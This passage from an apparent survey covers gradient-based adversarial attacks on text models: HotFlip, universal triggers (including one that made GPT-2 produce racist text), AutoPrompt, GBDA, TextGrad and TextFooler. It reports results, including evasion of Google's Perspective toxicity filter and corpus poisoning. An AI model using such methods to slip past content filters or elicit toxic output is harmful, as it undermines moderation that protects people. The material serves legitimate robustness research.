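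In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) compared greedy and beam-search versions of HotFlip by counting the flips needed to change a toxic-comment classifier's prediction. Random flips took an average of 56.0, greedy HotFlip took 13.8, a beam of 5 took 4.6, and a beam of 10 took 4.5. Almost all the difference between greedy and beam search came from comments that repeated the same profanities many times. On the other 85% of comments, the averages were 2.24 for greedy HotFlip, 2.18 for a beam of 5, and 2.16 for a beam of 10.

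Gil and colleagues also trained a second network to imitate HotFlip's choices, which made attacks 19 to 39 times faster. It needs no gradients from its target, so they could use it to attack Google's Perspective, a commercial toxicity detector, without its weights. The attack removed the "toxic" label from 42% of 136 toxic comments, with an average of 5.0 flips per comment. The average toxicity score fell only from 0.9 to 0.67, so the label often changed to "uncertain".

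### Why characters were easier to attack than words

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG's News, which contains news items in four classes. Their classifier builds a representation of each word from its characters. The attack used a beam size of 10 and could change up to 10% of the characters in an item. It could not turn one dictionary word into another, since that would be more likely to change the meaning. They ran the attack on a tenth of the test set, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time even when the classifier had to be at least 90% confident in the wrong class. When the required confidence was 50%, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. About 80% of its edits were flips, and it chose deletions twice as often as insertions. An attack that could only query the classifier with random character changes was much less effective.

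To test whether the edits changed the meaning, they took 600 news items that the classifier labelled correctly and altered half of them until the classifier mislabelled them. At least three crowd workers labelled each item. Their median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the altered ones. People could evidently still tell what the items were about, but this test does not measure whether they noticed the typos.

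The attack did far worse on a classifier that reads whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to be the same part of speech as the original and to have a similar embedding (cosine similarity above 0.8). They also ruled out replacing stop words such as "the" and swapping a word for another form of itself. On short film reviews, they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two flips, or 2% of the test reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one very negative review, replacing "good" with "terrific" in a remark about the film's name fooled the classifier.

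Part of their explanation is that swapping whole words often changes what a sentence means, while readers can usually recover a misspelled word. If "this was a good movie" becomes "this was a bad movie", the classifier should change its answer, so a word-level attack needs constraints that a character-level attack doesn't.

They also point to how the two kinds of model represent words. A word-level model has a fixed dictionary, but a character-level model computes a separate vector for any string, so its representations are packed much more densely and a small edit can move a word close to an unrelated one. After one edit, "local" became "loral", and the nearest words to its new vector included "moral" and "coral". They chose these examples from cases where the original word was no longer among the five nearest neighbours, so the examples don't show how common the effect is.

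The gap between 90% and 2% overstates the difference between the models, because the two figures come from different datasets and very different budgets, and the word-level constraints rule out most of the dictionary. TextBugger's results suggest that word-level classifiers are also vulnerable to misspellings. They are easy to fool with whole words, too, when the attacker doesn't have to find near-synonyms.

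### Triggers that work on any input

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, left the original text unchanged and put extra tokens in front of it. They aimed to find one short sequence, a universal trigger, that pushes a model towards a chosen output whatever text follows. Anyone can then paste the trigger into a new input without needing the model's weights.

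The search starts with a filler such as "the the the" in front of a batch of inputs. It computes the gradient of the loss for the chosen output with respect to each trigger token's embedding and averages it over the batch to get g. To replace a token a, it scores every token b in the vocabulary with (e(b) − e(a))·g, where e gives a token's embedding, and shortlists the k tokens with the lowest scores, because the attacker wants to reduce the loss. For a sentiment classifier, k was 20. The search then runs the model on the shortlisted tokens, keeps those with the lowest actual loss, and moves on to the next position. Scoring the whole vocabulary takes less compute than one forward pass of any of the attacked models.

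Wallace and colleagues also tried rounding to the nearest embedding, but the linear estimate converged faster, so they used it in all their experiments.

The triggers for film reviews could not contain sentiment words such as "awful". The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which reduced an LSTM's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger reduced it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger reduced it to 13%. A reader would notice the stray words but could still see that the review was positive.

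On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. When the second sentence did follow, putting "nobody" in front of it cut the accuracy of the two models used in the search from about 89% to 0.03% and 0.15%. The accuracy of a third model, not used in the search, fell from 90.88% to 0.50%, which is strong evidence that the attack transfers between models. However, "nobody" can read as a negation, so a person might also decide that the new sentence contradicts the first. The word "championship" is less open to this objection, and it also reduced the accuracy of all three models to below 1%.

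The gradient was hardly necessary on SNLI, because the models had learned a shortcut from the dataset that could be found by counting words. In the training data, "nobody" has the strongest association of any word with the contradiction label. Wallace and colleagues found that "no", "tv" and "naked", which they chose only for their association with that label, reduced one model's accuracy on the same kind of pair to between 1.45% and 3.77%.

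Choosing attack words from word counts was much less effective on SQuAD, where a model answers a question by selecting a phrase from a paragraph. The attacker puts a false answer such as "new york" in front of the paragraph and optimises the words around it. The table shows how often a model called BiDAF selected exactly the false answer. For the middle column, Wallace and colleagues drew 20 random combinations of words that tend to appear near real answers to each type of question, and kept the most effective one.

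| Question | False answer alone | With associated words | With gradient-chosen words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 48.3% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 44.0% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 46.7% |

They also attacked GPT-2, a language model that continues whatever text it receives. A nonsensical six-token trigger made the 117-million-parameter version produce explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples. The same trigger did so in 58 of 100 samples from the 345-million-parameter version, which they had not used to find the trigger. They labelled the samples themselves and acknowledge that such judgements are subjective.

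### Prompts found by the same search

The gradient estimate can also guide a search for tokens that help a model give the right answer. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used it this way in *AutoPrompt*, with BERT and RoBERTa, models trained to fill in missing words. To classify a film review, they added a few trigger tokens and a blank after it, then compared the probabilities that the model gave to words associated with each label. At each step, they used the gradient on one batch of examples to shortlist 10 or 100 tokens, then tested the model with those tokens on a separate batch to decide which one to keep.

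RoBERTa reached 91.4% accuracy on film reviews with a prompt found by the search and no change to its weights, compared with 85.2% for a handwritten prompt. BERT improved from 63.2% to 82.3%. On LAMA, a test of factual knowledge, BERT's first answer was right 43.3% of the time, against 34.1% for the best previous single prompt. The search needs labelled examples, which a handwritten prompt doesn't, and when one label is much more common than the others, the prompts often just make that label more likely. On two other datasets, the prompts did little better than chance.

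The best prompt for RoBERTa placed "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) tested whether individual tokens matter in other machine-optimised prompts by replacing them one at a time with an "unknown" token. This generally changed the model's output more than the same replacement did in ordinary prompts, so the garbled tokens had some effect on the output. Wallace and colleagues found something similar with their SQuAD triggers. Removing any token weakened the attack on the model used in the search, though it sometimes strengthened the attack on a different model.

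### How well the estimate predicts the true change

The estimate would be exact if the loss were a linear function of the embedding. In a real network the loss is curved, and the resulting error grows roughly with the square of the distance between the old and new embeddings, while the estimate grows only in proportion to the distance. Suppose the loss in the toy example has a second derivative of −1.2 in every direction. The true change is then the estimate minus 0.6 times the squared distance. For "poor", this is 0.86 − 0.87 = −0.01, and for "dull" it is 0.18 − 0.06 = 0.12. The method would pick "poor", which barely changes the loss, over "dull", which raises it. The ranking tends to favour distant tokens, for which the estimate is least reliable.

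*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024), a paper on attacks against search systems, compares the estimated ranking of swaps with their true ranking. The token ranked first by the gradient was the best choice 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time. A random guess from a large vocabulary would almost never be either, so the estimate is very informative, but an attacker who always chose the top-ranked token would usually miss the best swap.

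Cardoso and colleagues ran a more detailed test on Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. They searched for text that strongly activates particular features inside the model, using 50 features from different layers. They sampled swaps from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest and recorded which ones increased the activation. A token near the top of that list was hardly more likely to increase the activation than one near the bottom, but the largest increases were concentrated near the top.

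They describe this as a poor signal-to-noise ratio, which is fair for the order within the shortlist. But the shortlist is less than 1% of Gemma's vocabulary, and when they sampled tokens from the whole vocabulary, the higher ranks did contain more improvements. The objective may also be unusually hard for a linear estimate, because some features respond to only a single token. Even so, the gradient's advantage over simpler methods was small. A search that used the estimate beat a gradient-free search that drew its candidates from the model's own predictions on only 56.4% of 486 features.

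First-order estimates are more accurate when the change is continuous. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) scales down the internal vector for one token at one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes. The median drop was within about 10% of the prediction. The result covers only eight worked solutions to maths problems and the places where the vector mattered most, and a median can hide large individual errors. Scaling also differs from a swap because the vector shrinks along its own direction and never becomes another token's. The contrast with the rankings above suggests that much of the error comes from the jump between tokens, but no one has yet compared scaling and swapping on the same model and loss.

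The usual remedy is to shortlist swaps with the gradient, then choose between them by computing the true loss. Gil and colleagues, who note that HotFlip's estimate "is not guaranteed to be correct", built a version that runs the classifier on many more of the promising flips. It needed 3.2 flips on average, compared with 4.5 for HotFlip with a beam of 10, but each attack took 2.8 times as long. Wallace and colleagues likewise found that testing more candidates per position greatly improved their triggers. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes an attack that skips the backward pass and instead uses a linear map to predict the gradient from the model's internal state. The prediction can be rough because the attack still uses the true loss to make the final choice.

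*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses the same gradient estimate to work out how much each token in a response contributed to a reward model's score. This takes one backward pass instead of a forward pass for every token. Errors in the estimate matter more here than in an attack that tests its candidate swaps, because the estimate is the final result and is not checked.

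Checking the true loss also can't find a useful token that isn't on the shortlist. Cardoso and colleagues found that the gradient systematically undervalued some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting. A model's owner can produce such errors on purpose. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes sentiment classifiers altered to have misleading gradients. HotFlip changed 31.7% of the original classifier's predictions with one swap, but needed two swaps to change 31.4% of a manipulated version's predictions. Against another version, HotFlip swapped stop words first and the words that decided the prediction only later.

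## Optimising over mixtures of tokens

Continuous relaxation lets an attacker change every position in a text at once, in small steps, whereas HotFlip and the attacks that followed it change one whole token at a time. The model receives a weighted mixture of tokens at each position, and the attacker uses the gradient to improve the weights. At the end, the attacker replaces each mixture with a single token.

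### From weights to words

The procedure has five steps.

1. Make a table Θ with one row for each position in the text and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Give the original token in each row a high number and every other token 0.
2. Apply a softmax to each row, which raises e to the power of each entry and divides by the row's total. The results are positive weights π that sum to 1.
3. Average the embeddings of the whole vocabulary using these weights, and feed the average, ē = Σⱼ πⱼe(j), to the model in place of the original token's embedding.
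4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to Θ, adjust Θ by ordinary gradient descent, and repeat from step 2.
5. Pick one token for each position from the final weights, and run the model on the resulting text.

If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the mixed embedding at one position, the chain rule gives

∂J/∂Θ_b = π_b (e(b) − ē)·g.

At the start, nearly all the weight is on the original token a, so ē is close to e(a), and the expression is approximately HotFlip's estimate for swapping a for b, multiplied by π_b. The relaxation therefore starts with the same information as HotFlip, but it moves a little weight and computes a new gradient instead of swapping the token outright.

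The factor π_b can make these gradients tiny. In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) applied such a relaxation to FinBERT, a classifier of financial sentiment with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. A starting entry of 20 for the original token gave it 99.994% of the weight, and the derivatives of the softmax almost vanished. To test how far a linear estimate holds, they had to lower the entry to 10, which reduced the token's weight to about 42%. A mixture with usable gradients can therefore be far from any real text.

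A mixture can also affect the model in a way that no single word does. In the toy vocabulary, an equal mixture of "poor" and "dull" lies at (−0.55, 0.5), where there is no word. With the curved loss used earlier, this mixture raises the loss by 0.19, while "dull" raises it by 0.12 and "poor" lowers it by 0.01. If a rise of 0.15 is enough to change the label, the mixture changes it but neither word does. If the loss were linear, the mixture would raise it by 0.52, the average of 0.86 for "poor" and 0.18 for "dull", and the more effective word would always do at least as well as the mixture.

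### Sampling with the Gumbel-softmax

An attacker can reduce this gap by optimising the average loss over texts sampled according to the weights, instead of the loss of the average embedding. In the toy example, drawing "poor" or "dull" at random raises the loss by only about 0.055 on average, so the equal mixture would no longer look attractive. This is difficult because a random draw of a token has no useful derivative with respect to the weights.

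Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, get round this with the Gumbel-softmax, a differentiable approximation to such a draw. Their attack, GBDA (gradient-based distributional attack), adds random noise γ to every entry of Θ and divides by a temperature T before the softmax:

π̃ᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + γᵢⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + γᵢᵥ)/T).

Each γ is −log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. With this noise, the token with the highest total in its row is a random draw from the softmax weights. The temperature controls how close π̃ comes to selecting that token alone. Suppose "poor" and "dull" have equal entries, the other words have negligible weight, and the noise for "poor" is higher by 1. At T = 1, the mixture is 73% "poor" and 27% "dull", but at T = 0.1 it is more than 99.99% "poor". A low temperature therefore keeps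 the mixtures close to real words, but it also makes the gradients mostly tiny and highly variable from draw to draw.

Several groups had already used this method against text models. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a learning-based attack on convolutional and LSTM classifiers. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (2020) and Xu and colleagues use the Gumbel-softmax to train text generators against a classifier. The nearest precedent is *Knowing When to Stop* (2019), which tests whether models keep their output within size limits. It runs PGD on the token weights for one input, with Gumbel noise, and draws real tokens at the end. Guo and colleagues applied the idea to transformers, such as BERT and GPT-2, and added penalties for awkward or unfaithful text.

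GBDA minimises a sum of three terms:

L = margin loss + λ_lm × fluency penalty + λ_sim × similarity penalty.

The margin loss is the score for the right class, minus the highest score for a wrong class, plus a cushion κ. It is zero once a wrong class leads by at least κ. The cushion leaves some slack for the strength the attack loses when words replace mixtures, much as a large overshoot did for DeepFool. The fluency penalty measures how improbable the text is under a language model. The similarity penalty is 1 minus an average similarity between the original and new texts. To compute that average, GBDA uses contextual embeddings to match each original token with the most similar token in the new text, and gives rare words more weight. Both penalties accept mixtures as input, so GBDA can compute one gradient for all three terms together.

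Guo and colleagues start the original token's entry at 12 or 15, which gives that token about 84% or 99% of the weight with BERT's vocabulary. They take 100 steps with Adam, an optimiser that scales each entry's step by the size of its recent gradients, so a tiny π_b doesn't stop an entry from moving. Adam's first step is almost exactly a gradient-sign step. Each step uses ten random mixtures, and an attack takes about 20 seconds per text.

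After the optimisation, GBDA samples texts made of real tokens from the weights and tries them on the model until one succeeds or it has drawn 100. The tokens can change when the model's tokenizer splits the text again. For example, "jui" and "cy" spell "juicy", which the tokenizer might split into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens, and all the reported accuracies take it into account.

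The fluency penalty made a clear difference in the printed examples. An attack on GPT-2 changed its label for a news item from "World" to "Business" by turning "The European Commission" into "The eurozone Union" and accession talks with Turkey into talks with Barcelona. Without the penalty, the attack produced "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations". The similarity penalty is less dependable. In one sentence pair, "There is no assigned value" became "There is varying assigned value", which removes the contradiction the model was supposed to detect. GBDA can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them, because its table has a fixed number of rows.

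### GBDA's results and transfer to other models

In their best-known result, Guo and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier on AG News. The published version of their paper reports that accuracy fell from 95.1% to 3.5%, with a similarity score of 0.80 between the original and altered texts. The score comes from a separate sentence encoder and is 1 when the encoder represents both texts identically. The preprint's text reports a fall from 94.2% to 2.5%, but its table gives a starting accuracy of 95.1% and a similarity of 0.82. Across GPT-2, BERT and the multilingual model XLM, the attack cut accuracy on news, encyclopedia entries and reviews to between 0.1% and 7.6%, with similarities from 0.80 to 0.98.

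They also tested transferability by optimising the weights on GPT-2 and drawing up to 1,000 texts to try on other models. This black-box attack needs only the label the target gives each text. The table compares its results on BERT with those of a white-box attack on BERT itself and those of BERT-Attack, which replaces words by querying the target and uses no gradients. Figures in brackets are similarity scores.

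| BERT's accuracy | No attack | GBDA on BERT | GBDA samples from GPT-2 | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.1% | 3.5% (0.80) | 8.8% (0.69) | 10.6% (0.63) |
| Yelp reviews | 97.3% | 4.4% (0.94) | 2.6% (0.83) | 5.1% (0.77) |
| IMDB reviews | 93.0% | 1.8% (0.96) | 8.5% (0.92) | 11.4% (0.86) |

On Yelp, the samples from GPT-2 were more effective than the white-box attack, probably because they changed the text more and had ten times as many tries. Allowing many tries makes this an easier test than checking whether one fixed example fools a second model. Still, most of the attacks seem to have needed few tries. The average on AG News was 107 queries, and if each failure was counted as 1,000 queries, failures contribute about 88 of the 107. The successful attacks would then have taken about 20 queries each.

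The same weights also worked against three more transformers. Accuracy fell to 7.5% for ALBERT and 10.7% for RoBERTa on AG News, and to 12.1% for XLNet on IMDB. The attack was weaker when the source and target models were also trained on different data. Weights optimised on a GPT-2 classifier of IMDB film reviews reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on Yelp reviews to 26.1%, after an average of 319 queries. From Yelp to IMDB, BERT's accuracy fell to 11.1%.

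### TextGrad: choosing positions and tokens together

GBDA adjusts a weight for every vocabulary token at every position, which is about 1.5 million weights for a 50-token text. It also has no firm limit on how many tokens change. *TEXTGRAD* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) addresses both problems by separating the choice of where to change the text from the choice of what to put there.

TextGrad first uses a model such as BERT to generate 50 candidate tokens for each position. It removes antonyms, stop words and word fragments, and changes only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. In the discrete version of the problem, zᵢ is 1 if position i changes and 0 otherwise, and uᵢⱼ is 1 if candidate j is chosen for position i. The attacker may change at most k positions and must choose one candidate for each.

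The relaxation lets every z and u take any value between 0 and 1. The z values must sum to at most k, and the u values at each position must sum to 1. These constraints define a convex set, meaning any weighted average of two permitted settings is also permitted, so it is easy to find the nearest permitted setting. Each step of TextGrad works as follows.

1. Treat the current values of z and u as probabilities, and draw 20 real texts from them.
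2. Compute the loss and its gradient for each text, and average the 20 gradients.
3. Take a gradient step on z and u together.
4. Move the result back to the nearest permitted point, as in PGD.

For example, suppose k = 1 and a step leaves z at (0.9, 0.7, 0.2), which sums to 1.8. Subtracting 0.3 from every entry and replacing negative results with 0 gives (0.6, 0.4, 0), which sums to 1. Because each position is sampled separately, limiting the sum of z limits only the average number of changes, and a single sample can change more than k positions.

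TextGrad uses a margin loss that becomes zero as soon as the model's predicted label changes. From then on, only a fluency penalty drives the optimisation. After 20 steps, TextGrad samples 20 texts and keeps the most fluent one that fools the model. If none does, it restarts from different initial values, up to ten times.

The table gives success rates against BERT. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, and MNLI, RTE and QNLI are tasks about the relation between two texts. Greedy search uses the same candidates as TextGrad but doesn't use gradients.

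| Attack | SST-2 | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 93.5% | 94.1% | 71.9% | 70.5% | 74.5% |
| TextGrad, no restarts | 90.3% | 91.9% | 67.4% | 65.3% | 68.9% |
| TextGrad, no restarts or sampling | 78.3% | 85.4% | 59.0% | 55.1% | 54.2% |
| GBDA | 85.7% | 93.4% | 68.2% | 63.5% | 70.3% |
| Greedy search | 87.8% | 88.2% | 60.7% | 68.0% | 60.4% |
| Best gradient-free attack | 87.8% | 88.8% | 65.7% | 68.0% | 74.7% |
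| HotFlip | 56.1% | 54.4% | 45.5% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

Hou and colleagues claim that TextGrad improves on other attacks by at least 3% in nearly all settings. Against BERT, its lead over the next-best attack reached 3 points on only two of the five datasets, and a gradient-free attack did slightly better on AG News. The claim holds better for RoBERTa and ALBERT, where TextGrad led by 4 to 12 points, though Hou and colleagues could not run GBDA on those models. Choosing positions well matters most when an attack can change only a few words. When attacks on SST-2 could change at most 5% of the words, TextGrad succeeded 31.6% of the time and the best competitor 20.1%.

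GBDA's 70.3% success rate on AG News is well below Guo and colleagues' own result, in which the attack turned at least 96% of BERT's correct answers into errors. The strength of the similarity penalty, λ_sim, probably explains much of the difference. Guo and colleagues tuned it between 20 and 200, while Hou and colleagues set it to 200 on AG News because lower values produced very poor text. GBDA's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the value of λ_sim.

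TextGrad's examples transferred less well than its white-box results suggest. When Hou and colleagues exchanged SST-2 examples among BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, 50% to 65% still fooled the new model. They say that TextGrad transferred better than other attacks in nearly all cases, but BAE-R, a gradient-free attack, was slightly ahead in five of the six pairings. GBDA's stronger transfer results came from an attacker who could keep sampling new texts.

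### Adversarial training with TextGrad

An attack that needs only a few gradient steps takes little enough compute to run during training. Hou and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 against a five-step version of TextGrad without repeated restarts, then tested the model against the full TextGrad attack and three gradient-free attacks.

| Accuracy of BERT trained on | No attack | TextGrad | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BAE-R |
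|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 93.1% | 6.0% | 16.0% | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| TextFooler examples | 88.2% | 16.0% | 49.7% | 20.8% | 19.8% |
| TextGrad examples | 80.4% | 50.6% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 41.1% |

Training on TextGrad examples protected the model better against unseen attacks than training on TextFooler examples did, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered text by 12.7 points. An accuracy of 50.6% under attack is modest for a task with two labels, because a classifier that always gave the same answer would score about 50% on a balanced test set under any attack.

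### Where the rounding error enters

Nearest-word mapping optimises a point that can move anywhere in the embedding space, and all of its error comes from rounding that point to a word at the end. GBDA optimises the weights of a mixture of tokens, so each embedding is a weighted average of real tokens' embeddings, though it may be far from all of them. Its error comes from replacing each mixture with a single token, and the 100 draws give it many chances to find a text that still works as an attack after the replacement.

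TextGrad never needs to round a mixture, because it computes every loss on a real text. It uses the gradient at that text to predict the effect of other tokens, and this prediction has the same weakness as HotFlip's. Sampling real texts during the optimisation still helps. Without sampling, the success rate of the version without restarts fell by 6 to 15 points, and it did worse than a gradient-free greedy search over the same candidates on all five datasets.

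Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari found that a continuous estimate can mislead even when it starts from real sentences. They generated up to 40 paraphrases of each of 185 financial sentences and used a linear model to interpolate between them. The linear model predicted more label changes than the paraphrases produced. They conclude that a successful attack proves a weakness, but a failed search over a limited set of texts is only weak evidence of robustness.

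*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) attacks a search system and, like Sooksatra and colleagues' attack, uses a trained network to convert perturbed embeddings back to text. The network takes the perturbed embeddings of a whole document and predicts a token for each position. It can use the surrounding words, which nearest-word search ignores, but its predictions can also undo the perturbation.

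Relaxation has not become the standard method. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 text optimisers on large language models, giving each the same computing budget. GBDA did worse than most methods that rank swaps by gradient, although the original HotFlip came last.

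## What counts as a small change to text

Researchers usually count an attack on a text classifier as successful when the classifier's answer changes. But if an attacker replaces "fine" with "poor" in a film review, the right answer may change too, and then the classifier has made no mistake.

Deciding what counts as a small change is rarely a problem with images, because a small ℓ∞ limit keeps the altered picture looking like the original, and so its correct label stays the same. No single numerical limit preserves both appearance and meaning in text. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a line by Shakespeare. Changing "a summer's day" to "a winter's day" replaces only one word but changes the meaning, whereas "a 5umm3r's day" looks mangled but a reader can still recover the original line.

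Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, say an adversarial text should fool the classifier, resemble the original, read naturally and keep its original label. Morris and colleagues list similar constraints on meaning, grammar, the number of characters changed, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. They also note that keeping the meaning doesn't always keep the label. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label.

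### Measures of similarity and what they miss

Attacks rely on measures that a program can compute, because an attacker can't ask a reader about every candidate swap. The simplest is a count of edits, such as the share of words changed or the edit distance, which is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short runs of words two texts share. None of these takes account of what the changed words mean. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, an attack replaced the one word that made a remark a criticism, changing "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and the classifier's answer went from negative with 83.9% confidence to positive with 99.8%.

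Embedding similarity compares the old word with the new one, usually by the cosine of the angle θ between their embeddings. If the embeddings u and v both have length 1, then

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ,

so a minimum cosine is the same as an ℓ2 limit on how far the embedding moves. A minimum of 0.5 allows a distance of 1, and a minimum of 0.9 allows about 0.45. This is the closest thing to ε for a word swap, but words with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings because people use them in similar contexts. Xu and colleagues, in their later paper on grey-box attacks, give the example of "cheap" and "pricey". Counter-fitted embeddings reduce the problem by using dictionaries of synonyms and antonyms to pull the former together and push the latter apart. They still give each word a single vector, whatever its sense in the sentence. An attack that uses them turned a "surprisingly romantic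 ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

A sentence encoder is a network that turns a passage into one vector, so a program can compare two passages by the cosine similarity of their vectors. Swapping one word in a long passage may barely change the vector, even if the passage's verdict depends on that word, so only a very high similarity threshold excludes such swaps.

A part-of-speech check requires a replacement word to be the same part of speech as the original. It still allows "bad" to replace "good" and "compares" to replace "compare". The second substitution left one altered review with the phrase "i can't compares".

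Perplexity, like GBDA's fluency penalty, is low for text that is probable under a language model. It doesn't depend on the original text, so a fluent review with the opposite opinion scores well. Xu and colleagues used a related score, and when they attacked one of their classifiers with DeepFool, the altered reviews shared almost no wording with the originals but scored as slightly more fluent. They had first tried a BERT model trained to classify sentences as acceptable or unacceptable English, but it rated word salad as very acceptable.

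### How TextFooler works

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, uses several of these measures as filters. It is a black-box attack that needs only the probability the classifier assigns to each label.

1. Delete each word in turn, run the classifier on the remaining text, and record how far the probability of the original label falls. Rank the words by this drop.
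2. Take the highest-ranked word and list its nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embedding space, typically 50 of them.
3. Discard neighbours that are a different part of speech, and those that move the text too far from the original according to a sentence encoder.
4. Run the classifier with each remaining neighbour in place, and keep the swap that most lowers the probability of the original label.
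5. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, go back to step 2 with the next word in the ranking.

The version in TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks on text models, also leaves stop words alone and never changes the same word twice.

The first step replaces the gradient that TextBugger uses to rank words. It takes one query per word, whereas one backward pass covers all the words. The number of queries the attack needs therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, as Jin and colleagues point out. On film reviews that averaged 20 words, Morris and colleagues counted an average of 77 queries, so the ranking would take about a quarter of them.

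Jin and colleagues claimed that TextFooler preserves a text's meaning, its grammar and the label people give it. Later studies support the claim about the label much better than the other two, though mainly for long texts.

### Six attacks at the same strength

Xu and colleagues compared TextFooler with five white-box attacks on sentiment classifiers. Three are the embedding attacks that Gong and colleagues tested: FGSM (here called FGM), its variant that uses the gradient itself (FGVM), and DeepFool. The other two are TYC and a version of HotFlip limited to whole-word swaps. They attacked two LSTMs and a convolutional network, using Yelp reviews and single sentences from film reviews.

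Most attacks can fool a classifier more often by damaging the text more. To compare quality fairly, Xu and colleagues tuned each attack until the classifier's accuracy fell to roughly the same level. The table shows results for Yelp reviews of up to 50 tokens. Without an attack, the target LSTM was 96.8% accurate on these reviews. Identical texts score 100 on both similarity measures.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | BLEU | Sentence-encoder similarity |
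|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | 72.7% | 2.7 | −33.6 |
| FGVM | 77.8% | 4.6 | −20.9 |
| DeepFool | 72.1% | 3.1 | −28.5 |
| TYC | 75.3% | 41.2 | −7.6 |
| HotFlip | 75.3% | 80.0 | 38.1 |
| TextFooler | 73.6% | 88.5 | 84.1 |

In tests by Xu and colleagues, FGM, FGVM and DeepFool destroyed nearly all of the original wording, but the classifier still labelled more than 70% of the reviews correctly. The text was far more damaged than in the samples that Gong and colleagues printed, possibly because Xu and colleagues ran five steps of each attack.

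They then asked crowd workers to evaluate 50 texts altered by each of TYC, HotFlip and TextFooler at each of two attack strengths. The workers judged whether each text was a good paraphrase of the original, how natural it sounded, and whether its sentiment was positive or negative. Workers had to keep answering at least 80% of the control questions correctly. On the short Yelp reviews, only TextFooler produced acceptable paraphrases. HotFlip's texts sounded almost as natural as the originals when the attack was mild, but less natural when it was strong. TextFooler's strong attacks produced texts that sounded slightly more natural than the originals, but with only 50 texts per setting, this difference could be due to chance.

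All three attacks lost some of the original sentiment in fooling the classifier. Xu and colleagues conclude that the attacks "cheat" by reversing the opinion in the text, most clearly on the short Yelp reviews. HotFlip's versions of these reviews had high BLEU scores even though the workers judged them to be poor paraphrases. The sentence encoder's scores matched the workers' judgements better.

HotFlip's success on film reviews depends heavily on which word swaps the attacker may make. It reduced an LSTM's accuracy from 78.8% to 30.1% with one unrestricted swap per sentence, so at least 62% of the correct answers became errors. In an earlier test, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only near-synonyms and succeeded on 2% of reviews with one or two swaps. The tests used different classifiers, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

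### Limits that match human judgement

Morris and colleagues tested how much an attack's success depends on loose limits. They first checked TextFooler and a genetic attack, which keeps a population of altered texts and combines the most effective ones over many rounds. For each attack and dataset, they took 100 altered texts that had fooled the classifier. Ten crowd workers rated each text from 1 to 5 on how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that the researchers had set. Earlier studies had asked how similar the original and altered texts were, but Morris and colleagues argue that people call texts similar when most of the words match, even if the meaning differs.

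According to a grammar checker, 50% of the texts altered by TextFooler had more errors than the originals, as did 32% of those altered by the genetic attack. Workers shown a mix of real film reviews and ones altered by TextFooler told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits until workers agreed, on average, that the swaps preserved the meaning. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence-encoder similarity of at least 0.98, and rejected any swap that added a grammatical error. The table shows the effect on attacks against BERT.

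| | IMDB | Yelp | Short film reviews | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved (1–5), original limits | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | not rated | not rated |
| Meaning preserved (1–5), strict limits | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | not rated | not rated |
| Success rate, original limits | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Success rate, strict limits | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |

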